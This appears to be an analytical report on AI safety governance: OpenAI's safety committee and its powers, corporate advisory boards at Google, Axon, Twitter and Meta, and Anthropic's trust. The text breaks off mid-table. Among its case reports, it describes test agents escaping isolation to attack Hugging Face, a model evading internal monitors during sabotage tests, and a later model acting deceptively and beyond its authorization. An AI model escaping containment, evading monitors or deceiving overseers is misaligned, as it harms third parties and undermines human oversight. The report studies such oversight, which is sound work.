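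OpenAI had just disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on AI safety. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described the committee as a new team with the same task, led by the chief executive who had dismantled the old one. The executives on the committee knew the models well, but they were largely reviewing their own work.

Nakasone and Kolter, the two members who joined that summer, were both outside directors. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI said his technical knowledge would help the board with governance. After they joined, insiders still held six of the eleven seats.

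The larger change came in September 2024, when the committee finished its 90-day review. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the company's own experts left, leaving only Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had resolved any safety concerns, according to OpenAI's statement on its voluntary commitments (2025).

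Shrinking the committee removed the people whose work it was reviewing, but it also reduced the committee's expertise, since Kolter was the only machine learning researcher among the four members who stayed.

It is less clear why OpenAI made the committee independent. Altman was a member when the committee recommended the change, so he may have supported it. OpenAI was also facing criticism of its safety record. Delaware's attorney general didn't open her review of the company until 9 October, so the change was not a condition of that review.

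### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have stopped the non-profit from overseeing the commercial business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for a different plan. In October 2025, both agreed not to object to a structure in which the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation.

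Their conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table gives the terms that matter most for the committee. In the quotations, "NFP" means the non-profit, "PBC" the public benefit corporation and "SSC" the committee.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
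| Power to halt | The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release |
| Approval | A contract between the non-profit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security |
| Composition | The committee's chair "will not be a director on the PBC Board", but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors |
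| Overlapping directors | Within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair must serve only on the non-profit's board |
| Resources | The company must provide the staff and services the non-profit reasonably needs, "without compensation" |
| Notice | California must receive advance notice of "any material changes to the SSC's authority", and Delaware of "significant changes in corporate governance" |

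Most of these terms protect the committee's existing position and powers. The committee was already part of the non-profit's board, and the memorandum states that it "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. OpenAI can no longer quietly take that power back, because neither side can end the California memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

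The attorneys general can also act where members of the public cannot. Delaware's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission. This duty is stricter than the usual one for directors of a public benefit corporation, who must also weigh shareholders' financial interests.

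The agreements protect the committee's powers better than its members' seats. They set no number of members, no length of term and no grounds for removal. The only rule about who may serve concerns the chair. California has a right to advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, so the foundation's board could replace a member without telling the state first. Delaware's broader wording might cover such a change if it counts as significant.

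The agreements describe the committee's power both as a right to approve and as a power to halt, so it is unclear whether a tied vote would block a model or let it proceed. Neither the contract that sets out the approval right nor the September 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's authority is public.

### Overlapping directors

In June 2026 the foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this arrangement helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". A single group of directors has advantages, since two boards with different members might receive different information or block each other's decisions.

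The foundation's strongest right over the company is to appoint and dismiss its directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, argued that this right is greatly undermined because the foundation and the company have almost identical boards. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI did not answer when the news site CalMatters asked for details of how it would protect the foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

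The foundation also has a financial stake in the company, which was about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. A director who serves only on the foundation's board therefore still belongs to an organisation that gains if the company's value rises, though the foundation is supposed to spend that money on its mission.

The overlap weakens some of the other safeguards. For instance, if the company and the foundation disagree about how much support the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. This rule formally favours the foundation, but most of the board's members also direct the company that has to provide the support.

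In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, objected that both men run companies that are important OpenAI customers. A customer may want safe products but also early access to powerful ones. After the appointments, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and Kolter was still the only one who did not.

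### The appointment of Paul Christiano

On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The OpenAI Foundation cited his technical judgement and government experience as reasons for the appointment. It called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. His record fits that explanation. He also filled a gap in the committee's expertise, since Kolter had been its only machine learning researcher.

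In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control: 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour they can verify.

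A company looking for a compliant reviewer would be unlikely to choose someone who publishes such views on the day of his appointment. But OpenAI could benefit from his reputation even if the other members outvoted him.

Another criticism concerns Christiano's work as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. The foundation says he will recuse himself at the center from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses the most direct conflict, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

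His appointment came seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline for a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. It clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's wording is less clear, because OpenAI promised in the memorandum that a "current" director would serve only on that board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed the memorandum, a newcomer would not count, and one of the directors at that time should have left the company's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board.

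After the appointment, nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on the company's board. Those nine can outvote the other two, even under a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, which would take eight votes.

The committee is better balanced than the full board. Assuming D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members, three of its five members are also directors of the company, so Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade only one of them to win a vote.

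### How a release decision reaches the committee

The committee comes at the end of a process that OpenAI's managers control until then. Under the Preparedness Framework and the 2025 agreements, a decision about a major model passes through four stages:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards meant to contain them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and then makes a recommendation.
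3. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to release the model.
4. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision. It can ask for more information, require further safeguards, or delay or halt the release.

The person who decides in the third stage also appoints the advisory group that makes the recommendation in the second. An independent committee may therefore be judging a case prepared entirely by people who answer to the chief executive. The committee can ask for more evidence, but only if it knows what is missing.

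The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it does not mention that the committee sits within the non-profit or can halt a release. Breaching the newer Frontier Governance Framework can expose OpenAI to penalties under California's AI safety law, but that framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI could therefore reduce the group's role without necessarily breaching the framework that the state can enforce.

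In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under its research organisation. This changed who manages the people who carry out the first stage, but not the committee's membership or legal powers.

The move could still affect what reaches the committee. Research managers want to finish new models, so they may pressure staff who report bad results. But safety staff who work closely with researchers may also find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. No one has published a comparison of test reports from before and after the move that would show which effect was stronger.

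At about the same time, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure, shortly before the company's July security incident became public. By September, Saachi Jain held the post. She and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, explained the safeguards for OpenAI's next model to reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

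### Delays before the summer of 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information before its final review had also led to delays. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

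Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. The published excerpts do not show which models were delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI fixed in the meantime. Waiting a week for one more test would be much weaker evidence of the committee's independence than a month's delay that lost the company customers.

The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

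### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later.

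The committee's authority covers safety practices in model development as well as releases. So although nobody had proposed releasing these models to the public, the committee could have asked why tests continued after the first warnings, if anyone had told it about them. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

### What the committee did about Astra

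The release of OpenAI's Astra model two months later tested the committee's role even more clearly. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its framework. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

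OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Some of OpenAI's test results supported the release. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

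Deciding whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring took judgement, and the framework offered little guidance. It did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them to the framework before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the company classified Astra as Critical before it had added them. The committee's right to demand more than the written thresholds require was therefore especially important.

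OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of its three statements about Astra. The committee had a right of approval, so it presumably either approved the release or chose not to stop it. But the statements do not show whether it asked for any of the delays or required any of the safeguards. Kolter's two formal requests came before his testimony in May, so they cannot explain the delays in August. Christiano joined six days after the release, so he had no vote on it.

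Later in September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, Astra 6.1. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", and also fell short in telling users what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Reports described Astra 6.1 as more deceptive than earlier versions. OpenAI was therefore willing to hold back a finished model for safety reasons, but its managers may deserve the credit rather than the committee. Jain's published comments don't mention the committee, and Christiano's arrival a few weeks earlier is not evidence that he influenced the decision.

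### Whether the committee became stronger

The committee is stronger than it was in May 2024. Insiders no longer hold a majority, and the committee, which could previously only advise, can now delay releases. The attorneys general made that power harder to remove. Christiano's appointment added expertise and a second member from outside the company's board. The July appointments increased the number of directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards, but neither appointee is known to have joined the committee.

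The foundation's board could still undo much of this by changing the committee's members. If three of the five members wanted to stop a release, the board could add one director who supports it, which would leave them without a majority. If the release needs the committee's approval, the board would have to add two. Six of the foundation's eleven directors could normally make these appointments, and nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board.

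Kolter and Christiano could respond to such a move by objecting publicly or resigning, and an attorney general could argue in court that the foundation's directors had betrayed its mission. Replacing Kolter as chair would be harder than replacing an ordinary member, because Christiano is the only other foundation director who currently qualifies. To choose anyone else, the foundation would have to appoint a new director or take an existing one off the company's board.

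A shortage of staff could weaken the committee without any change in its membership. All its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor indicated that the foundation had no AI safety researchers of its own, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Without experts at the foundation, the committee depends heavily on Kolter, Christiano and whatever the company's staff choose to show it.

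## Outside advisory boards at Google, Axon, Twitter and Meta

Members of an outside advisory board usually have none of the legal powers or duties that members of OpenAI's safety committee have as directors. The table compares five such boards, of which only Meta's still operates in its original form.

| Board | Size | Who chose the members | What happened | Company's reason | Effect on decisions |
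|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's review panel, 2016–2018 | 9 | DeepMind | DeepMind closed it when the health unit moved to Google | A British panel did not suit a global business | Some improvements while it lasted, then no equivalent |
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, 2016–2022 | About 100 groups and experts | Twitter | Twitter dissolved it | It was not the best way to get outside views | Hard to trace |
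| Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018–2022 | About 12 | Axon, at least at first | Axon bypassed it and nine members resigned | The public needed to discuss the idea after a school shooting | Axon paused the project |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | 8 | Google | Google cancelled it after nine days | It could not work as intended | None, because it never met |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | 20 at first, 40 planned | Meta and the first co-chairs, later the board and its trustees | Meta cut its funding | Lower costs and new priorities, according to press reports | It still overrules Meta on content |

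### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind Health was a unit of DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. Because the work involved patient records and a Google-owned company, DeepMind appointed nine unpaid outsiders in 2016 to scrutinise it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that he had known none of them beforehand and wanted people "who could be angry and critical".

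DeepMind chose the members of its Health Independent Review Panel but gave them a lot of freedom. According to the panel's first annual report (2017), the panel set its own agenda, controlled a yearly budget of £50,000 and could hire any expert without the company's approval. Members signed no confidentiality agreements and were free to speak to the press. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

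The panel's chair, a former member of parliament, gives two examples of how it used this freedom (Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*). The panel hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the data centre, and published the results in full, including a handful of minor faults. It also commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's use of patient data from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. The UK's data regulator later agreed, but found that the Royal Free had broken it.

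The membership rules became more formal in 2018, partly because the panel had complained that DeepMind selected members in an ad hoc way. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out the new rules in its second report. Members would serve one-year terms, normally for up to three years, and receive £6,157 a year. The panel's chair and a company representative would jointly nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final decision. Suleyman, who had launched the health unit, held that post, so he could reject any nominee.

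Three new members replaced three of the original nine that year, and Huppert stepped down as chair under a term limit the panel had set for itself. There is no sign that DeepMind was removing critics.

In its second report, the panel also warned that many of DeepMind Health's promises went further than the law required and might not last if the unit's managers left or if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered a change. It recommended that DeepMind Health find a way to make its public commitments hold even if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise.

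Five months later, in November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, but did not mention the panel. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind would shut the panel down, in a story reprinted by the trade association BIIA (*UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*). A company spokesperson said the panel had been designed for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort.

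The panel closed soon after its warning, but there is a plausible business reason for moving Streams to Google. Google had just hired an experienced hospital executive to run its health work and could offer Streams a much larger market. Huppert himself said at the time that he was confident Google would handle the data judiciously, and that hospitals would keep control of it.

The spokesperson's explanation is less convincing as a reason for having no panel at all, since Google could have enlarged the panel or included members from other countries. According to Huppert, neither of the groups that took over DeepMind Health's work adopted anything equivalent. Julia Powles, a legal researcher and critic of the original data deal, told the Financial Times that DeepMind's promise to keep patient data separate from Google was "meaningless without a contractual back-up".

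Fixed terms and a ban on removing critics would not have saved the panel, since it ended along with the unit it reviewed. Because members had signed no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind also could not tell them about plans at Alphabet that required them, even though the reviewers had identified Alphabet as the main threat to DeepMind's promises.

While it lasted, the panel changed how DeepMind Health worked. The company dealt with the security faults, and Huppert credits the reviewers with transforming its approach to clinical evidence and involving patients. He thinks some of the improvements survived the move to Google.

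### Google's 2019 council

Google tried a broader board a few months later. On 26 March 2019, its head of global affairs named the eight members of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). They would meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as the use of face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

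The members included a philosopher, a mathematician, a former US deputy secretary of state and the chief executive of a drone company. The most controversial was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council then collapsed very quickly:

- **30 March:** Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned, saying the council was not the right place for him to do this work, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reported.
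- **1 April:** Google employees called for James's removal because of her comments about transgender people and immigration. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 signatories.
- **4 April:** Google ended the whole council, explaining that it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

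The employees had asked Google to remove one person, James. Google could have done so and either continued with six members or replaced both James and Acquisti. Removing James would have let staff influence the membership and might have provoked conservatives, while keeping James might have led to more resignations. Google avoided that choice by closing the council, but it also lost the advice of the members nobody had objected to.

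The council's critics and defenders disagreed about the purpose of membership. The employees argued that by choosing James, Google had put "proximity to power" ahead of the wellbeing of transgender people and immigrants. On this view, a seat is a kind of endorsement, and an opponent of people's rights should not advise on technology that may harm them. Bryson, a member of the council, defended it in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019). She wrote that Google had looked for forceful critics with very different backgrounds who would still listen to one another, and that it never intended the council to control the company. In her view, a member's job was to notice what Google's own staff would miss.

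Bryson also said that the council's members were first going to spend a full day testing a draft policy on face recognition, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them all year. She argued that everyone, including the groups the critics wanted to protect, would be less safe because that meeting never took place. Her claim can't be checked, because nobody knows what the council would have recommended or whether Google would have listened.

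In this case, the pressure to change the membership came from employees, and there is no evidence that Google wanted a more compliant board, so it differs from the usual worry about capture. But the way Google appointed the board probably made the dispute worse. It announced a complete list, and even the members learned late who their colleagues would be. An open call for nominations or a comment period might have brought out the objections before anyone was appointed.

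### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter created its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 to get advice on matters such as harassment, child safety and suicide prevention. By 2022 it had about 100 members, mostly civil society groups. Twitter chose them, and the council had no say over individual posts or accounts.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon promised a new content moderation council with widely differing viewpoints. He said Twitter would restore no banned accounts before the council met. In November he restored several prominent accounts, including Donald Trump's, although no council had met. Musk said he had promised activist groups the council in return for their not attacking Twitter's advertising income, and that the groups had broken the deal.

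The existing council was still in place, but the new management had not met with it. On 8 December three members resigned publicly, saying that the safety of Twitter's users was declining. Musk responded by accusing them of failing for years to act against child exploitation, though they could only advise. Four days later, shortly before the remaining members were due to meet company representatives online, Twitter told them by email that it was dissolving the council. Its stated reason was that the council was not the best structure for bringing outside views into Twitter's work.

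Musk's public attack on the three members suggests that he was hostile to at least part of the council, but it does not prove that the resignations caused the dissolution. He was cutting staff and closing programmes across Twitter, and might have closed the council anyway. The stated reason has some plausibility, since a council of 100 groups could be slow and unwieldy, but Twitter did not replace it with a smaller one.

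The effect of losing the council on decisions is hard to separate from the effects of Twitter's other changes that autumn. Musk had already restored the accounts while the council existed, so he did not need to dissolve it to overcome any opposition. Its loss mattered more for smaller questions, where staff had been able to consult specialists before changing a feature or a rule.

### Axon's Taser drones

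Axon makes Taser stun weapons, body cameras and software for the police. Its AI Ethics Board included specialists in technology, policing and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but its members believed they had influenced the company. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with helping to keep face recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media.

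In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where doing so might prevent an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls the trial would need and began writing a public report.

Sources disagree about the size of Axon's ethics board. Schuett and colleagues report eleven members, Fortune (2022) reports twelve, and Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans to build taser-equipped drones*, reports thirteen. Eleven must be too low if twelve people voted.

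A few weeks after the vote, and shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much more ambitious plan. It would station armed drones and live-streaming cameras in schools and other public places. The board had warned against this kind of constant surveillance for years. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, which its operating principles required.

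According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith argued that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. That is a reason to speak publicly, but it doesn't explain why he could not consult the board first. Smith later acknowledged that the company had moved quickly because of the shooting.

The board's members had accepted that Axon could overrule them, and it had done so before, but nine of them resigned when it broke its commitment to consult them. If the board had twelve members, at least one of the nine must have voted for the original trial, since only eight had voted against it. More members therefore objected to the way Axon announced its plan than had objected to armed drones.

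Axon paused the project on 5 June, three days after announcing it. The members' resignations probably contributed to the pause, along with the wider public outcry. Their resignation statement is dated 6 June, but Smith was already responding to the resignations when he explained the pause. According to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*, he called the resignations "unfortunate" and said that Axon needed to find out whether the technology was viable and whether it could address public concerns.

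In late 2022 Axon announced a new body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. Schuett and colleagues note that it gives feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". The old board had also been concerned about racial equity, since its members feared that surveillance drones would most harm communities of colour. But a council that reviews only some products may never be asked about the most contentious ones. Axon could therefore reduce the chance of another public conflict by narrowing the council's task, even if it chose equally critical members.

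The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had bought a maker of military drones since the pause. By then, most of the people who had closely examined Axon's drone plans had left. Buying such a company is different from putting armed drones in schools, and there is no evidence that the old board would have objected to every product the new subsidiary made.

### How Meta's Oversight Board is protected

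Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protection than the other four boards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed it as a "supreme court" for difficult decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The company, then called Facebook, completed the charter in September 2019 and gave the board the power to overrule Zuckerberg on content, as AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported.

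The table sets out the main protections in the charter and the trust, and the influence that Meta keeps.

| Way to weaken the board | Protection | What Meta can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove critics | Trustees can remove members only for breaking a code of conduct, and never for their decisions on content | Appoint the trustees |
| Appoint friendly members | A committee of the board selects candidates and the trustees appoint them | Suggest candidates, as the public also can |
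| Stop paying | Money already in the trust cannot go back to Meta | Decline to add more |
| Rewrite the charter | Changes need the agreement of Meta, most trustees and most board members | Refuse changes that the board wants |
| Ignore decisions | Rulings on content bind Meta unless following them could break the law | Reject wider recommendations, or change the content rules |

Meta had more influence at the start, when it chose the first four co-chairs and then selected the other members with them. The original members can stay until about 2029 if the trustees keep renewing their three-year terms. By then, most of the people Meta helped to choose will have left.

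The charter's rule on removal addresses the problem that Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu modelled, where members keep quiet for fear of retaliation. A member cannot be removed mid-term for ruling against Meta, but the trustees could still decline to renew the member's term. Chinese directors dissented slightly less in their first term than in their last, which suggests that the prospect of non-renewal could discourage dissent.

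The charter also sets a minimum of 11 members and anticipates a full board of about 40. The board began with 20 in May 2020 and had 23 in 2022. Panels of five decide individual cases and the full board reviews their drafts, so having fewer members mainly reduces the number of cases the board can hear. If the full board voted on every case, so many empty seats would give the people filling them a great deal of power. Twenty new members who all agreed with Meta could have tied the vote against the original 20.

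### What Meta can do without changing the membership

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. Zuckerberg argued that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". In April the board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The board could not reverse the changes. It decides whether Meta has applied its content rules properly and in line with its values and human rights commitments, but Meta writes the rules.

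Changing the rules can have as much effect as changing the members. If a post breaks a rule in December and Meta deletes that rule in January, the same five panel members may then reach the opposite decision about the post, even if they judge it just as carefully. Similarly, an AI developer could get a different recommendation from the same safety panel by raising its own risk thresholds.

The board can recommend new rules, which Meta may reject but must respond to publicly. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has implemented about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That is a high rate for non-binding advice, but the figure counts a clearer notification to users and a major policy change equally, so it could overstate the board's influence on the questions Meta cares about most.

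The board's other main weakness is that it depends on Meta for money. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta committed $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022, and at least $30 million a year for three years from 2024. Meta cannot take back money it has put in the trust, which protects the board from a sudden cut after an unwelcome ruling. But the trust needs refilling every few years, and Meta could use each negotiation to put pressure on the board.

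In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Platformer's sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Staff expected another round of layoffs. One option was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other companies.

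Platformer linked the cuts to Meta's need to pay for AI infrastructure and its growing use of automated moderation. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reported that they came in a year when Meta had dismantled much of its moderation system. Neither account shows that Meta was punishing the board for particular rulings. A company that had lost interest in moderation would probably have spent less on the board even if the board had always agreed with it.

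The immediate threat receded in May, when Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had promised enough money for the board to operate through 2028. Meta also renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations. The new sum was $13 million, less than half the minimum that Meta had earlier promised for a single year. The trust may have had other money left, so $13 million may not be the board's whole budget. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had transferred only half of a smaller portion set aside for 2028, because the two sides had not settled the board's future.

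Part of that dispute is about the board's wish to advise AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents that Meta has not moved ahead with. The rule that prevents Meta from rewriting the charter alone to weaken the board also prevents the board from expanding into new work without Meta. Finding other clients might make the board less dependent on Meta's money.

The board has continued to criticise Meta publicly since the cuts. It overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a British local politician, finding that the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections, including its temporary removal of No Kings, a US protest movement's Instagram account (Oversight Board, 2026). They had found "recurrent enforcement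 failures" (The Korea Times, *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation*, 2026). Meta apologised for removing the account and blamed automated systems. It also said that technical errors had affected campaign advertisements in Brazil, and denied favouring a candidate there.

These examples are evidence that financial pressure has not silenced the board, but they do not show whether members have become more cautious in cases that attract less attention. A better test would compare how often the board overturned Meta's decisions before and after the cuts, allowing for the fact that Meta refers some of the cases and may now refer different ones.

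The board is also an imperfect template for an AI safety board, because it reviews content and has no authority over model releases. It ruled on the deepfake as a Facebook post, and could not have stopped a company from releasing the software that made it. Most of its decisions concern posts that people have already seen or that Meta has removed, and Meta can still take down or restore a post. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A safety board therefore has to decide before the release, when waiting is expensive for the company and the harm is still uncertain.

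Losing an individual content case also does Meta little harm, because deleting one video does not delay a product or affect the company's income. Meta's acceptance of binding rulings on such cases is therefore weak evidence that it, or any other developer, would accept one against a major model.

### Whether resignation gives members leverage

Members of an advisory board can resign in protest, but this puts pressure on the company only if it still wants their reputation and expertise. OpenAI's employees had more leverage when they threatened to leave in 2023, because the company needed them to build its models.

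Acquisti's resignation from Google's council probably encouraged its critics, but he had not asked for a change and did not get one. At Twitter, three members out of about 100 left, and the company closed the council within days. Its new owner had shown no interest in the council's approval, so losing it mattered little to him. The protest at Axon was harder to ignore. Three quarters of the board left at once, during a national argument about school shootings, and the company had not yet built the product. Axon also sells to police forces and city governments, which answer to the public.

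Even at Axon, the members gained only a pause. They had lost confidence in the company more generally, and resigning did not restore its duty to consult them or give them a say in the next board. They also lost a benefit of membership that they had described in their statement, the chance to see what police technology companies were planning and warn the public and lawmakers. They could speak more freely after they left, but they had less new information to share.

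Objectors give up less by resigning from a purely advisory board, whose votes don't bind the company, than from a body with binding votes, where their side needs their votes. Their resignations may still leave the company with a friendlier board. If all eight opponents of Axon's trial were among the nine members who resigned, every remaining member who had voted on it had supported it.

A credible warning that members will resign may be more effective than the resignation itself, because the company can still keep them by changing its plan. Friedman pleaded with Smith before the announcement, but it is not publicly known whether he warned that most of the board would leave. However, members who threaten to resign over every disagreement will soon lose credibility, and a company that wants them gone may welcome their resignations.

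Members who can publish their findings can object without resigning. DeepMind's reviewers and Meta's Oversight Board both criticised the companies that paid them, and kept their seats and their access to information. Axon's board was preparing a public report when Smith made his announcement about drones in schools. If the members had been able to publish it as soon as they voted, customers and journalists would have known about the 8–4 vote before the announcement.

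## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its board. The trustees can choose directors, unlike the members of an outside advisory board, who can object, publish or resign.

Anthropic changed much of its structure before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. On 26 October it published its Form S-1, the document US companies must file before such a sale, and it amended the form three times before trading began on 19 November, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. The new structure gives Anthropic's founders and employees special voting rights, including a way to overrule the trust. The founders are not publicly known to have overruled the trust, and the trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director, so the governing documents show only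 what each group could do.

### How the trust elects directors

The trust holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits and is mainly for electing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the designers' account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust would gain power gradually, electing one of five directors, then two, then three. The steps depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

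The board later grew to seven seats. The table shows who held them on 7 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Who elected the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
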